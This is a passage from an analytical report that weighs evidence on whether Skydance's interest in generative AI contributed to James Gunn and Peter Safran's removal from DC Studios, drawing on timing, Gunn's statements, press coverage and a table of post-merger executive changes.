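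The date of the removal was more flexible. If the insiders who spoke to Fuster and Gonzalez are right, Ellison was planning it before the sale closed on 6 October, at least two weeks before the company published the date of the call. He could then have announced it at almost any time. There were 25 weekdays from the closing to the call, inclusive, so one picked at random had a 4% chance of being the day of the call.

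The shared date does not favour either explanation, because Ellison had a reason to settle DC's leadership by 9 November whether or not AI influenced him. The merged company held its first earnings call that day, and Skydance wrote in its letter to shareholders that "new leadership teams are in place". It would have been awkward to write that and replace the heads of DC a week later.

Ellison's remarks on the call give little evidence either way. According to Frank, he welcomed Latcham by speaking of the company's "incredible treasure trove of storytelling". An executive who had changed DC's leadership because of AI might have mentioned technology when welcoming him. But he might also have avoided the subject, since telling investors that a popular director had lost his job over AI would have invited a much bigger protest.

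The early planning rules out the call or the reaction to it as the cause of the removal, but it doesn't rule out AI as a motive. Ellison was already talking about AI in filmmaking in March, so he could have had both plans in mind at once.

### What Gunn has said about AI

Gunn has been publicly hostile to some uses of generative AI. In June 2023, Boing Boing (2023) repeated a Comic Book Resources report that he had assured fans the DCU would not use AI art in its animation. Hollywood's writers were on strike at the time, partly over AI.

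His later remarks were about material made by fans. TheWrap's *James Gunn Shares Disgust for Fan-Made AI ‘Superman’ Trailer* reports that he shared a clip of the French channel France 2 showing an AI-made trailer, and added three vomiting emojis. The channel had used the trailer in a report on a documentary about Christopher Reeve, who played Superman in the 1970s and 1980s. Futurism reports that when a fan posted an AI-generated picture of the actor Brandon Sklenar as Batman, Gunn joked that it would be weird to cast "an AI Batman with a 14 inch arm", referring to the picture's faulty perspective.

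The promise about animation is the best evidence that Gunn and Ellison had something to disagree about, because it was a policy for the studio Gunn ran. Ellison predicted on the November call that every department would use AI tools. If he meant to include the artists on DC's animated series, his prediction conflicted with Gunn's promise.

Gunn's promise does not establish that he and Ellison disagreed about AI. It was three years old when Ellison took over, and it covered artwork in animation. Gunn could have kept it and still let his staff use AI to plan a shoot or remove a wire from a shot. None of the three reports describes a production on which DC Studios used a generative tool or turned one down.

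The jokes about fan-made images are weaker evidence, because a director can find a picture ugly without objecting to the software that made it. A studio can also object to strangers generating its characters and still use AI itself. Warner Bros. Discovery sued the image company Midjourney in September 2025 over pictures of characters including Superman and Batman, while Warner's chief executive, David Zaslav, was promoting AI to investors.

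DC's comics publisher has taken a firmer position, which people could easily mistake for Gunn's. Red Hot Cyber's *DC Comics takes a stand* (2025) reports that Jim Lee, the publisher's president, told New York Comic Con in October 2025 that DC Comics would not use AI for its stories or illustrations as long as its leadership stayed the same. Lee does not run DC Studios, so his promise does not show how Gunn made films. But Skydance now owns the publisher too, and if it pushed Lee to abandon his promise, that would be a good reason to re-examine what it wanted from Gunn.

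### Whether anyone reported a quarrel over AI

None of the trade press accounts of the removal, as relayed by other sites, mentions AI as a point of dispute. Neither the published extracts from Gunn's farewell post nor the summary of the post in *James Gunn Issues Lengthy Statement On DC Exit* (2026) mentions AI.

A real quarrel could have stayed out of the news for several reasons. Gunn still works for Skydance, so he has good reason not to criticise its technology. The company's unnamed sources may prefer discussing *Supergirl*'s losses, which reflect badly on Gunn, to discussing AI, which might reflect badly on them. Film reporters may not have asked. The summaries on other sites may also omit details from the original articles.

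The lack of any mention of AI in accounts of Gunn's removal is stronger evidence against a link if reporters were likely to hear of a quarrel over it. To illustrate with invented numbers, someone might start with a 20% estimate that AI was a main reason. They might also assume that every account would leave AI out 40% of the time if it was a main reason, and 95% of the time if it was not a reason. The lack of any mention should then lower their estimate to about 10%. People who knew enough to describe resentment of Gunn's power would probably have known if he had refused to use AI, which the company favoured.

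If AI was only a minor irritation, the silence is much weaker evidence. Reporters might miss something that small 80% of the time, in which case the same calculation would lower the estimate only from 20% to about 17%. It is quite possible that Ellison found Gunn old-fashioned about AI and removed him for other reasons.

### Latcham's record

Latcham's reported duties do not include AI, and his title is ordinary for a studio executive. Coverage of his appointment focused on his years at Marvel. These details are consistent with the company wanting an experienced producer of superhero films.

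Latcham's own opinion of generative AI is unclear, and his career offers few clues. He left Marvel in 2017, years before generative AI became a contested issue at studios. His Marvel films relied heavily on computer-generated effects, but so do most superhero films. For *Dungeons & Dragons: Honor Among Thieves*, which he produced, the filmmakers built several creatures as puppets and costumes. That suggests he has some affection for handmade effects, though the directors may have been mostly responsible for the choice.

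Even an enthusiastic statement about AI from Latcham would be weak evidence of a link. Suppose 70% of the people qualified to run DC were favourable to AI. An owner who ignored the subject would choose a favourable candidate 70% of the time, and one who cared strongly about it might do so 95% of the time. Learning that Latcham was favourable would therefore raise the odds that the owner cared about AI, rather than ignored it, by a factor of only about 1.4.

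Even if Latcham has little enthusiasm for AI, that would not rule out a link between AI and the leadership change. His bosses, Dana Goldberg and Josh Greenstein, could decide on AI tools for every studio in the film group. Ellison would then need someone at DC who would accept their decision rather than someone with strong views of his own. Gunn would have been harder to overrule because he reported directly to Ellison and had made a public promise about AI art.

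Latcham's actions would be more useful evidence, but he has only just started and has had no time to make a film. An early sign would be whether he keeps Gunn's promise about animation.

### Who stayed and who left

*Skydance Announces Leadership Team* (Lambert, 2026) reprints the 5 October press release in which the company listed Gunn and Safran among 15 executives who would report to Ellison and Kreiz.

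The table below covers the main creative executives in film, television and streaming. The source for most of the later film appointments is *Skydance объявила руководство киностудий Paramount и Warner Bros. после слияния*, a report on the Russian film site Фильм Про. It also confirms that Latcham would replace Gunn and Safran.

| Executive | Previous role | After the merger | Stated or reported reason |
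|---|---|---|---|
| James Gunn and Peter Safran | Heads of DC Studios | Removed | None stated; reports cite results, costs and their power |
| Michael De Luca and Pamela Abdy | Heads of Warner's film division | Left | Paramount's film heads took over both studios |
| Bill Damaschke | Head of Warner's film animation | Left | To concentrate on producing |
| Casey Bloys | Head of HBO and Max content | Also oversees Paramount+ originals | The streaming businesses combined |
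| Jesse Ehrman | Warner film executive | Promoted to president of Warner's film group | None reported |
| Michael Ireland | Warner's president of production | Kept | None reported |
| Richard Brener | Head of New Line, a Warner film label | Kept | None reported |
| Dana Goldberg and Josh Greenstein | Heads of Paramount's films | Now run both film studios | One leadership team for all films |
| George Cheeks | Head of Paramount's television business | Also oversees Warner's television studio and channels | The television businesses combined |
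| Don Granger | Skydance producer | Joint president of Paramount's film group | None reported |
| John Lasseter | Head of Skydance Animation | Kept | None reported |

Granger shares his new post with Kira Goldberg, whom Skydance hired from Netflix. She and Latcham are not in the table because both came from outside the two companies.

The departures of De Luca and Abdy are the easiest to explain. mxdwn Movies' *Michael De Luca And Pamela Abdy Out As Merger Looms* (2026) connects them with the takeover, which left one company with two sets of film chiefs. Skydance told shareholders that a single leadership team would make better use of its scale, while each studio kept its own creative staff. Ray's *Skydance Film Chiefs Assure Staff Movie Divisions Will Function Independently* (2026) reports that Goldberg and Greenstein had already promised employees in October that the film divisions would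 operate independently.

Results may have mattered less in the case of Michael De Luca and Pamela Abdy. Ellison replaced them even though he admires *Sinners*, which they had approved. Фильм Про's *Майкл Де Лука и Памела Абди покинут руководство Warner Bros* points out that Zaslav had announced new contracts for the pair less than a year before, after hits including *Sinners*. Taylor (2026), in *Pam Abdy and Mike De Luca's WB Legacy*, praises their taste and their "big swings" (ambitious gambles).

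Other departments lost Warner executives whose jobs had a counterpart at Paramount. MediaPost's *Skydance Names Execs From Paramount, Warner Bros* (2026) reported on 13 October that the two heads of Warner's American advertising sales were leaving, and that Paramount's chief revenue officer would keep his title in the new company. At the end of the month, Manfredi (2026) reported in *Skydance Finalizes Comms Team With Many Warner Bros. Execs Leaving* that many of Warner's communications executives were also leaving. The head of Warner's consumer products business was the latest to go, on 24 November, according to Manfredi (2026) in *Skydance Global Products & Publishing Sets Leadership Team*. A dispute over how to make films would not easily explain so many exits.

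However, overlap does not explain the removal of Gunn and Safran, because Paramount had no superhero division of its own and Skydance had to recruit a successor from outside. The explanation must be more specific than the merger, and could in principle include AI as well as the reasons the press reported.

### Why the list cannot show a pattern

Someone looking for a pattern could read the leadership changes as the company clearing out anyone who might object to AI. Gunn, who promised not to use AI art in DC's animation, is gone, and so is Damaschke, who ran Warner's film animation. De Luca and Abdy backed directors with unusual ideas, the sort of people who might resist AI.

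The same table also supports the opposite explanation. Bloys is one of Hollywood's strongest creative executives, whose series include *Succession* and *The White Lotus*, and Ellison gave him more to run. Lasseter, like Gunn, is a director who was put in charge of a studio, and he kept his post. He also directed *Toy Story*, the first fully computer-animated feature film, so one could argue that Ellison favours artists who like technology. With so few people, one can find two or three good examples for almost any theory.

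Even the most obvious pattern, that Warner's people did worse than Ellison's, has weak support. The table lists nine people from Warner and five from Ellison's side, and all five who left came from Warner. If the departures had fallen at random among the 14 people, all five would have come from Warner about 6% of the time. But Gunn and Safran lost their jobs in one decision, and De Luca and Abdy in another. Counting each pair in the table as one case leaves three departures among 11 cases, and all three would fall on Warner's side by chance about 21% of the time.

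Ellison had already changed Paramount's management after buying the company in 2025, when Brian Robbins, who ran its film studio, left. Most executives who remained in 2026 were people he had chosen or decided to keep. A fair comparison would include the earlier departures and many executives too junior to make the news.

Testing for a pattern that involves AI would be much harder, because it would require knowing what each person thought of AI before the merger. Gunn's remarks provide that information for one of the 14. Even if opponents of AI lost their jobs 60% of the time and everyone else 30% of the time, a very large difference, a researcher would need about 40 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. The merged company may not have 40 creative executives who have publicly spoken against AI.

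### Appointments to run AI work

None of the 15 executives in the October press release has AI in their title, although a company that reorganised its leadership around AI might be expected to put someone in charge of it. The closest role is chief product officer, held by Dane Glasgow. The company promised to name more executives once the sale closed, so someone at a lower level may be in charge of AI.

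The technology appointment closest to the removal was announced a day after it. Manfredi (2026), in *Skydance Product & Technology Taps Paramount's Efrain Miron as Chief Commercial Officer*, reported that Miron would help shape business models and form partnerships as the company looked for new areas to invest in. Those partnerships could include AI companies, but his role is commercial and has no apparent connection with DC. Nobody has suggested that either the removal or the appointment caused the other, although they were slightly closer together than the removal and the AI remarks.

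Dennis Cinelli, the chief financial officer, has the clearest background in AI. According to Skydance's *Leadership* page, he was previously finance chief of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, and helped it secure a $14 billion investment from Meta. But he also held senior posts at Uber, and his current employer's heavy debt gave it other reasons to want someone who had handled very large deals.

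The lack of an AI chief is only weak evidence against the causal claim, because Ellison has kept responsibility for AI himself. According to the October press release, Kreiz handles daily management and the merger, while Ellison handles long-term strategy, creative direction and technology. Any conflict between a filmmaker's wishes and the company's plans for AI would therefore probably reach Ellison.
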